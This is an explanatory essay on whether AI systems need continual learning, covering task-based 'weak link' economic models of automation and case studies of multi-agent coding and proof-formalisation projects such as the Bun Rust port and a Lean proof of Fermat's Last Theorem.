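The same window holds two working years at the lowest rate and less than a month at the highest. The proposal assumes the work is mostly text. Video footage takes up many more tokens than a transcript, so video editing would be one of the harder jobs to fit in. But the system might not need perfect recall, since a person who read a manual a year ago may have kept the skill even after forgetting the wording.

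Context windows would also have to grow. In early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. Patel told Amodei that users notice models getting worse as the context gets much longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model has to keep intermediate results for every token in its context, which takes up scarce chip memory. It may also handle long inputs badly if its developers trained it on shorter ones.

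Even with a large enough context window, the model would still have to work out which parts of the record matter. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that earlier models brought up their notes where they didn't belong and that newer ones do so less. It predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make a modest form of continual learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027.

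### Other limits on the same work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay, including the claim that learning on the job is very useful. But he thought the lack of this ability was not the main obstacle for most useful tasks. AI systems of the time could not match what a human programmer does in three hours, which leaves little time for learning on the job. He blamed confusion and poor skills as agents. He accepted that Patel's podcast work might be an exception.

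Later events support Greenblatt on programming. By February 2026, Amodei was describing engineers who had stopped writing code. In November, Patel cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Yet Patel said the models still lacked the learning abilities he thinks they need. Something other than the lack of continual learning must have been limiting this work, because better models achieved much more without it. Continual learning might have raised output further.

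Greenblatt also questioned whether models and people learn in fundamentally different ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Patel thinks this is nothing like how his editors improved. Greenblatt guesses that people at work do something similar when they notice that a piece of work went well or badly and adjust. Models judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples, but he regards both as differences of degree and thinks AI is improving on both.

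The evidence that models now need fewer examples to learn is disputed. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) suggests that recent progress owes more to broader and better training data than to models learning more from each example. Patel set out the optimists' answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month. They argue that inefficient training matters little because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. That works for skills that many customers need, but not for skills specific to one customer, such as the way a particular laboratory stains its slides.

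### Specialising models by trade

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on narrower material, is a compromise between using one general model and training a separate model for every small task. Firms could do it in layers. A legal AI company might fine-tune a general model for law, then for the law of one country, then for a single large firm and one of its departments. The model could get the remaining details from documents in its context window. Firms have had little reason to do this while new general models arrive so quickly, but specialised models would be worth more if general progress slowed, which is relevant to Patel's forecast of what would happen if progress stopped.

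Some forms of fine-tuning require few resources. In low-rank adaptation, developers leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of additional weights. According to Transformer, these weights take up about as much memory as a short phone video, but the method suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

Running a model costs more if a customer needs its own complete set of weights, because chips work most efficiently when they process thousands of requests with the same weights at once. In August 2026 Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a single user with personal weights might get a hundred times less out of the same computing power, while a large company could generate enough requests to avoid this loss.

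Layered fine-tuning is therefore a good answer to Patel for a bank or a large law firm, but not for a podcaster with a few editors. The economic effect could still be very large, because AI systems could transform much of the economy without taking over every niche job. But fine-tuning happens in separate rounds, so if a client changes its mind between rounds, the model has to learn this from its context until the next one.

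### What AI companies and researchers expect

Continual learning is difficult partly because new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Leading companies have nevertheless expressed optimism. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle.

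In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some of a model's weights change quickly in response to new information while others change slowly to preserve what it has already learned. HOPE, a small model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work, and the lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted the method would be enough by itself. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

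By February 2026 Amodei was saying that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of success within a year or two, but that most of the economic value would arrive without it. Much of the field seems to have taken a similar approach. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues report in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing what is in the context window.

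Researchers at smaller companies were more cautious in a September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked what technical failure would best explain it if there were no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, named poor generalisation and a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, and that the bottleneck then becomes the areas where it is still weaker, its poorer judgement or its inability to check its own work. His answer is closer to Greenblatt's view than to Patel's, because the limit moves from one weakness to another.

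Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the context-window approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so agents have to keep updating what they know. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

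Amodei has also suggested that it might be safer to leave continual learning out. In another interview in February 2026, he pointed out that Anthropic's agents ran on fixed weights, so millions of copies were in effect the same agent, which made it easier to keep their behaviour in line with human intentions. He thought that a ban on continual learning might even be a realistic subject for an international agreement. The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* gives a related reason for caution: many methods of evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a model that doesn't change. Patel accepts that continual learning would create such problems, and proposes that governments inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of relying on a check before release. Leaving out continual learning would sacrifice little if long contexts can replace experience, but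 if Patel is right about jobs, it would mean giving up a large part of what AI workers could do.

### Predictions that separate the two sides

Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years (early 2027 to early 2029), an AI video editor would match a person with six months' experience. Patel's original date was 2032. The gap is probably smaller now, since Patel now forecasts expert-level AI in every field by 2030, which would presumably include video editing. Douglas's prediction for 2026 looks too early by Patel's standard, given his remark about GPT-6 in the last week of November.

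Amodei and Patel disagree more about how much AI can achieve without continual learning. Amodei expects trillions of dollars in revenue from broad training and in-context learning alone. In December 2025 Patel expected hundreds of billions by 2030, even with significant progress on continual learning. Amodei's colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel in 2025 that even if AI progress stopped, white-collar tasks would be automated within five years, because companies could collect training data for each of them. Patel estimated in response that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

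A company could test part of this without waiting for AI progress to stop. Patel's team already uses a bot that suggests edits from a file of his preferences and picks out clips for him to review, according to a paid advertisement that accompanied his September discussion. The company could hire a human editor and set up an AI editor on the same day, then give both the same feedback for six months. The AI editor could keep any notes, but the company would not change the model, because a newer one might do better for reasons unrelated to experience. Patel's argument implies that the human editor will improve much more, whereas Amodei's implies that an AI editor with a long enough context window should keep up.

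## The case that the weak links are tasks, not abilities

No AI system has learned to edit Patel's podcast as well as his staff do, but the podcast still comes out because the staff edit it. Economists who model automation divide production into tasks rather than abilities and ask which tasks limit total output. Like Khoja and Hiscott, they compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but their links are tasks that a person or a machine could do. In these models, a missing ability matters only if it leaves a necessary task undone or slows it down.

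### Task qualities that multiply

The basic model comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each task a quality, *q*, which is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a particular worker has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 may describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always leaves a flaw that takes 5% off the price. With *n* tasks, expected output is

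y = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where *k* is the amount of capital, *a* determines how strongly output responds to it, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, small faults across many tasks can greatly reduce the product's value. Ten tasks at 0.99 leave about 90% of the full value, and ten at 0.95 leave about 60%. If nine tasks are at 0.99 and one is at 0.5, the product keeps 46% of its value. Perfecting the other nine would raise this only to 50%, while improving the weak task to 0.6 would raise it to 55%. Hiring more people for the weak task doesn't help in this model, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

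Improving one task also helps more when the other tasks go well. If the other nine were at 0.9 instead of 0.99, raising the weak task from 0.5 to 0.6 would add four percentage points instead of nine. A weakness that hardly mattered in a poor AI system may therefore matter more as the other tasks improve.

In the model, *q* measures how well someone does a task, and the firm chooses who does it, so it supports the engine comparison less than it seems to. If an AI system does nine tasks and a person does the tenth, the tenth *q* is the person's. The order of the tasks matters too. In a version of the model where workers can spot a faulty item before passing it on, early mistakes waste little, so firms put their best workers at the end. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. By the same logic, an unreliable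 AI system wastes less work when it writes a first draft than when it makes the final check.

### The scarcest task sets a ceiling

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. Where Kremer's model concerns quality, theirs concerns how much of each task gets done. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, total output is

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

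Here Y₁ is the amount of the first task, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes the exponent inside the brackets negative. A plentiful task then adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce one adds a lot, and a larger sum means lower output. If every task but one were infinitely plentiful, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. With finite amounts, output is lower, so it can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

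With an elasticity of 0.5 and three tasks, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Suppose a firm answers letters from long-standing customers. Someone has to read each letter, find what the firm promised the customer earlier, and draft a reply. An AI system without memory reads and drafts at a rate of 100, in arbitrary units, but finds earlier promises at a rate of only 1. The table gives the firm's output under several arrangements.

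| Arrangement | Reading | Past promises | Drafting | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system does everything | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.98 |
| A clerk recalls the promises | 100 | 10 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Same clerk, AI ten times faster | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.8 |
| A search tool finds the promises | 100 | 50 | 100 | 25 |

If a clerk handles past promises, output cannot exceed 10, however fast the AI system reads and drafts. Giving that task to a search tool only half as fast as the AI system's reading would help the firm far more than making the AI system ten times faster.

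The formula closely resembles Fourati's generalised mean, with *p* equal to (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to *p* = −1, the strictest value Fourati used, and Jones and Tonetti's usual value of 0.3 corresponds to about −2.3. Jones and Tonetti therefore penalise weak links more heavily than Fourati does. Yet a zero for memory need not reduce output to zero in their model, because it combines amounts of finished work rather than test scores, as Fourati's does.

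### More than one way to do a task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the total output of a task is what people produce plus what machines produce. If a clerk writes twenty letters and a machine writes thirty, the total is fifty. People and machines are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, and a firm switches to the machine when a dollar spent renting it produces more than a dollar spent on wages.

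The model also allows for inventions that add new ways to do the same task. Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly, as things people have always had to do, such as tilling the soil. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. They choose the cheapest method available. A tractor has few of a farmhand's abilities, but this doesn't make tilling a weak link.

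A missing ability therefore creates a weak link only if no other procedure, human or machine, does the task well enough. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at a given task by only about half a percent a year, so a task left to people improves slowly while everything around it speeds up. In the letters example, using the clerk replaces a near-total failure with a ceiling of 10. Memory still matters to the firm, but how much depends on the clerk's speed and on whether anyone can build the search tool.

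*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a related model of AI research with two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let AI systems do more research with the same computing power, on tasks they can already do. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The faster AI system in the table is an efficiency gain, and the clerk soon limits how much it helps. A system that could recover the promises itself would be a capability gain.

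The assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task can be challenged. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that people often work with AI to produce something together, and suggests that machines may make people more productive at the tasks that hold back growth. A clerk with a good search tool might recover promises faster than either could alone.

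Joint production also makes tasks harder to separate, which matters for Patel's argument. Recovering a promise is a separate step that a firm can give to someone else. But knowing what an audience likes affects every cut an editor makes, so the firm cannot easily assign the remembering to a person and the cutting to a machine. Jones and Tonetti's examples from the car industry, such as assembling engines and installing windscreens, are much easier to separate. Their model is a good argument against the claim that a memory score of zero must limit all work, but a weaker argument against the claim that it limits jobs like video editing.

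### What weak links do to growth

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, as Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much the economy would gain if some tasks became infinitely productive while the amounts of all other tasks stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

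(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, or half of labour income.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The March version of the paper gives 18% for cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, slightly below what the formula yields. The gains are small at low elasticities. But the calculation doesn't account for what the people who used to do the cognitive work would do next. If some of them moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would become less scarce and output would rise further.

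For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

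If machines could never do 5% of tasks but became infinitely productive at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. In the slower simulation, however, the results look almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people. We could therefore learn little from decades of ordinary growth about whether a permanent weak link exists.

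These figures are still changing. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines' productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than human and general productivity combined. In the March version, they compare machines with people alone and estimate a difference of at least three points. Jones's slides for a talk in May showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast simulation. Jones and Tonetti describe the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture.

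### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the algebra. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and an hour on a task produces *a* units of quality. With equal time on each task, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines take over *k* of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is higher than before whenever

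θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

If a worker splits eight hours evenly among four tasks, and each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, each task has a quality of 2. Output is the product of these qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task and does it just as well, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the others, and output rises to about 38. Output rises even with a much worse machine, as long as its quality is above 0.84, or 42% of the worker's original quality, although the firm must also pay for the machine.

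The result depends on the assumption that more time always produces proportionally better work. In Kremer's model, no task can be done better than perfectly, and a bookkeeper whose sums are already right gains nothing from another hour of checking. The focus effect should be largest where people are short of time and their work could still improve a lot.

People sometimes learn one task by doing another. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, models clusters of tasks linked this way. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster has little effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect, because workers no longer need the practice. Patel's editors, for instance, may learn what his audience likes partly by searching for clips, so a machine that found clips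 for them might save them less work than it seems to.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating others, and that firms may have to automate several tasks at once even if the technology improves smoothly. Partial automation can also raise workers' pay, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Jones cites radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans. Growing demand for scans could also explain it, so the example is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

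Automating the last task in a job is different because the firm no longer needs the worker. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm pays the $10 million and keeps the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm also saves the worker's whole wage. One commenter on the article inferred that workers in such jobs could become steadily more valuable until they were suddenly replaced. By the same reasoning, a new ability such as better memory might do little for a job in which machines still fail at many other tasks, but transform a job in which it is all they lack.

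### Bottlenecks outside the machine

Some weak links have nothing to do with what AI systems can do. In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, points out that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, researchers would still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, give them the drugs and wait for the results. The US Food and Drug Administration would still require people to review each application. The rate of approval would then be the limit, and a more intelligent model would not increase that rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, as further limits.

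Mollick also thinks weak abilities matter. He writes that a system is "only as functional as its worst components", and that without memory AI systems will struggle with many tasks that people can do. His examples of work that AI could not yet take over include reading medical images, because its vision was too weak, and any task that allows no errors. Even a small gap can keep people involved. One system updated medical reviews in days but could not email researchers for unpublished data because it lacked access to email, which no test of cognitive ability would have revealed.

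Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, used the term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that keeps a whole system from advancing. Mathematics was once an obvious weakness of language models, but it improved quickly once companies worked on it. Better image generation similarly made AI systems better at making slides. If companies fix the worst weaknesses first, a very low score shows both where a system is limited and where it may soon improve.

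In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so nobody can direct research at a particular weak link. Coey thinks this makes their forecasts too low, because firms would have a strong incentive to target weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data and reaches a related result. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, firms in the model put a disproportionate share of their capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation eventually covers every task. The parallel with Hughes's idea is only partial, because this capital performs the tasks rather than funding research.

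But effort doesn't guarantee a solution. Companies had already been trying to solve continual learning for some time, and Patel said that GPT-6 still could not work as his video editor. Mathematics may be a misleading precedent because developers can check mathematical answers automatically and generate as many practice problems as they like.

### Why harm may arrive before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Making a product requires every necessary task to go well, so a bad enough failure in one task can ruin it. With ten tasks at a quality of 0.99, perfecting one raises output by about 1%, while an attacker who pushes one down to 0.1 destroys about nine tenths of it. Jones's examples are someone using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An uneven system could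 therefore be very dangerous while still unable to replace an office worker.

An attack also has weak links. A person who uses AI to design a virus still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and a failure at any step may stop the attack. Defenders can also keep backups, so that one damaged part doesn't disable the rest. Jones's asymmetry is therefore most worrying for attacks carried out almost entirely in software, where AI systems are strongest and few steps require a person.

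### How good is the evidence for a low elasticity?

The small gains in Jones and Tonetti's calculations depend on an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one. If it were one, making any task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on a large literature about how easily capital replaces labour, which nearly always finds elasticities below one. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, which also reflect firms' freedom to automate more tasks when labour becomes expensive.

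*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues against applying such figures to AI in a particular firm, because an elasticity for the whole economy may differ substantially from the one inside a company, and "capital" covers too many kinds of equipment for the figures to reveal much about AI. The review also criticises some of this research for treating substitution as a fixed feature of technology, when it partly depends on how firms organise work.

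Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. In *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones explained that computers got cheaper faster than firms found uses for more of them. A low elasticity predicts that the share will fall as computers get cheaper, but they were also getting cheaper in the 1990s, when the share rose. The model can explain that rise if computers were taking over new tasks quickly at the time. The share therefore depends on both the elasticity and the pace of automation, and neither can be inferred from the share alone.

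Jones and Tonetti also test their theory against history. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in productivity, because better machines would have kept improving the same few tasks. For data on automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also assume a low elasticity from the start, so the exercise can't show that it is low.

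*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a more direct test, using data from AI companies. It estimates how easily researchers' work can replace computing power from 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For computing power in general, the elasticity is about 2.6, which means researchers can easily make up for a shortage. For the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, it is about −0.1, effectively zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The estimates fall on opposite sides of one, each by more than two standard errors. Whether researchers can make up for a shortage therefore depends on whether progress requires large experiments, and 27 observations are too few to determine that.

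Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity matters less than how soon machines take over the remaining human tasks. In the letters example, if the fast AI system could also recover past promises at a rate of 1,000, output would jump from 9.8 to 333, even with the elasticity still at 0.5. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, whereas Jones and Tonetti think people may be needed for decades to rewire old buildings or help a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, but thinks most will be shortages of things like energy.

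## Whether notes, files and long context do the work of memory

In the letters example, a search tool that finds past promises helps the firm more than a model ten times faster. Many AI products already include such tools, especially products for programmers. GitHub (2026) advertises that its programming agent, Copilot CLI, "remembers across sessions". But GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on a test that didn't let it use these tools. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them to rule out "compensatory strategies".

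The model stays the same between sessions, but the files it uses change. Whether those files can serve as memory depends on what goes into them and whether the agent finds it again.

### How an agent carries work between sessions

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a large program, and the job takes several sessions. The scaffold puts the request and some standing instructions in the context window. As the agent opens files, edits them and runs the program, everything it reads or writes is added to the context. Models tend to get worse as the context gets very long, but the agent has all of this text word for word until the session ends and the context is lost.

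A large program may not fit in a model's context window. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in early 2026. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than five million tokens, while the leading commercial models could then take in one or two million.

When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold can compress its contents. *The codex-rs Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, counts tokens and, near the limit, replaces older messages with a structured summary while leaving recent ones intact. A summary keeps the main decisions but loses detail, sometimes including the reasons for a decision, as Patel found with Claude Code. These losses can compound if the agent summarizes its own summaries. Codex once did this, which degraded long sessions until OpenAI fixed it. If each summary kept a hypothetical 90% of the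 important details, ten rounds would leave about 35%.

Notes in a file outlast the session. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a software project with a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for agents on how to work on the code. Codex wrote the first version. Notes keep their exact wording, but they contain only what someone thought to write down, and they can become wrong when the program changes.

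An agent can also search a large collection of documents, which preserves the originals, but it has to know that there is something to look for. A human assistant who remembers that a client hates exclamation marks will notice one in a draft without looking anything up. A file of standing instructions can let an agent do the same for a few dozen preferences, because the agent reads it at the start of every session. Thousands of preferences would take up much of the context window.

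Version-control software gives programmers a record that most other workers lack. It stores every saved change to the code, along with the date, the author and a short message. An agent can use this history to recover an earlier version or find out when a line changed. The history omits whatever the agent tried and abandoned before saving, and it includes the reasons for a change only if someone wrote them in the message.

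The other record is a set of automated tests, which are small programs that run the main program and check the results. If someone has written a test for a requirement, the test keeps checking it even after everyone has forgotten why the requirement exists. When a change to the program makes a test outdated, the test usually fails and someone notices, whereas an outdated note gives no warning.

### Eleven days with 64 agents

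In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many of the faults that made Bun crash. The work took 11 days. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak and that the job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

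Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI bill therefore comes to about $55,000 for each engineer-year of work it replaced, not counting his own time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts are an expensive substitute for memory, but in this project, using AI this way probably cost less than the engineers' salaries would have.

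The agents read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or about 113 tokens read for every token written. Much of this difference arises because each step in a session sends the earlier context through the model again. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and 72 billion of the tokens read qualified for this lower price.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data in the program's data structures had to exist and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Once the method worked, an agent could translate a file by reading the original, the guide and the table, without knowing what had happened in earlier sessions.

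The translated program did not run at first because the Rust compiler, which turns code into a working program, found about 16,000 errors. The scaffold saved them in a file, grouped them by part of the program and divided them among the 64 agents. Later, failing tests served as the list of remaining work. In the first full run 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Running the compiler or the tests again gives an up-to-date list based on the current code, so an agent that has never seen the project can start on the next item.

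Sumner deliberately withheld information from the agents that reviewed new code. At least two agents reviewed each piece, and they saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the agent that had written them. Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. A reviewer who remembers why a change seemed sensible may be less likely to notice that it isn't, so better memory would not have helped here and might have done harm.

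Sumner provided much of the continuity. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He also chose to translate the whole program at once, because he had ported other software years earlier and thought a gradual port would be worse. He remembered that lesson, so the agents didn't have to. The programmer Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of that sophistication came from Sumner.

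The Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite, with no tests missing, on all six types of computer that Bun supports. Claude Code has run on it since June. Sumner lists 19 bugs that the port introduced, all of which have been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Better long-term memory would not have prevented the first mistake of this kind, but an agent that learned from it might have avoided some of the others.

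### Fourteen weeks on a moving target

Eleven days is a short time in an office job. GitHub took 14.5 weeks to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agents, which is itself a scaffold that runs the agents' sessions, tools and calls to the model. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that agents wrote most of the new version's more than 800,000 lines of Rust, using about $120,000 worth of tokens. In GitHub's own tests, the new version ran at least three times as fast as the old one.

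The engineer in charge, Stephen Toub, replaced the old software piece by piece while his colleagues kept adding features to it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review before they join the main program. There were about nine a week, averaging more than 6,000 lines of new code each. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, with old and new parts running side by side.

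Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to fail on work that takes weeks, but this project didn't depend on a single long context. Each accepted pull request left working code that the next session could start from.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović thinks this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use it. But no person read all 800,000 lines. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Downie (2026) quotes his estimate in *Making the migration affordable* that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

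### A proof of thirteen million lines

Anthropic's largest example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 Claude wrote a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had started the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years.

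Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematics library, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents produced about six billion tokens, nearly nine times as many as in the Bun port. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

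The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab some of them belong to, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

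Suppose theorem A follows from theorems B and C, and C follows from D. The platform records these links and which of the four theorems already have proofs. If B and D have proofs, an agent starting a session can see that C is ready to work on. It can look up D's statement without reading another agent's proof of it. This saves a lot of reading, since the finished proof has about 440 lines for each theorem it uses.

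Once the proof assistant Lean has checked a proof, later proofs need only the theorem's statement, which makes the statement an unusually good summary. Few other kinds of work can be summarized so safely. A summary of a long conversation may omit something that matters later, and a manager who reads that a supplier is reliable may still need to know who concluded this and when.

The method also worked in a smaller experiment, in which Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The agents worked together only through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

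### How much of the record already existed

Bun, the Copilot software and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all existed before the agents started. Bun's old code showed what the new code had to do in almost every situation. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. On one operating system, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. GitHub also had a working original of the Copilot software. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already published.

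The Fermat project needed more new material than the ports did. Its proof was written for mathematicians, so it left out steps that seem obvious to them, and it relied on earlier results that nobody had yet put into Lean. The agents started with an outline and had to write most of the detailed record themselves.

Two other projects started without any code to copy. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. It can build Linux, a very large operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, so an average session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines. In each session, an agent had to get almost everything it needed to know about earlier work from the shared files. But C is precisely defined, and an attempt to build Linux either succeeds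 or fails, so the agents still had an outside standard to work towards.

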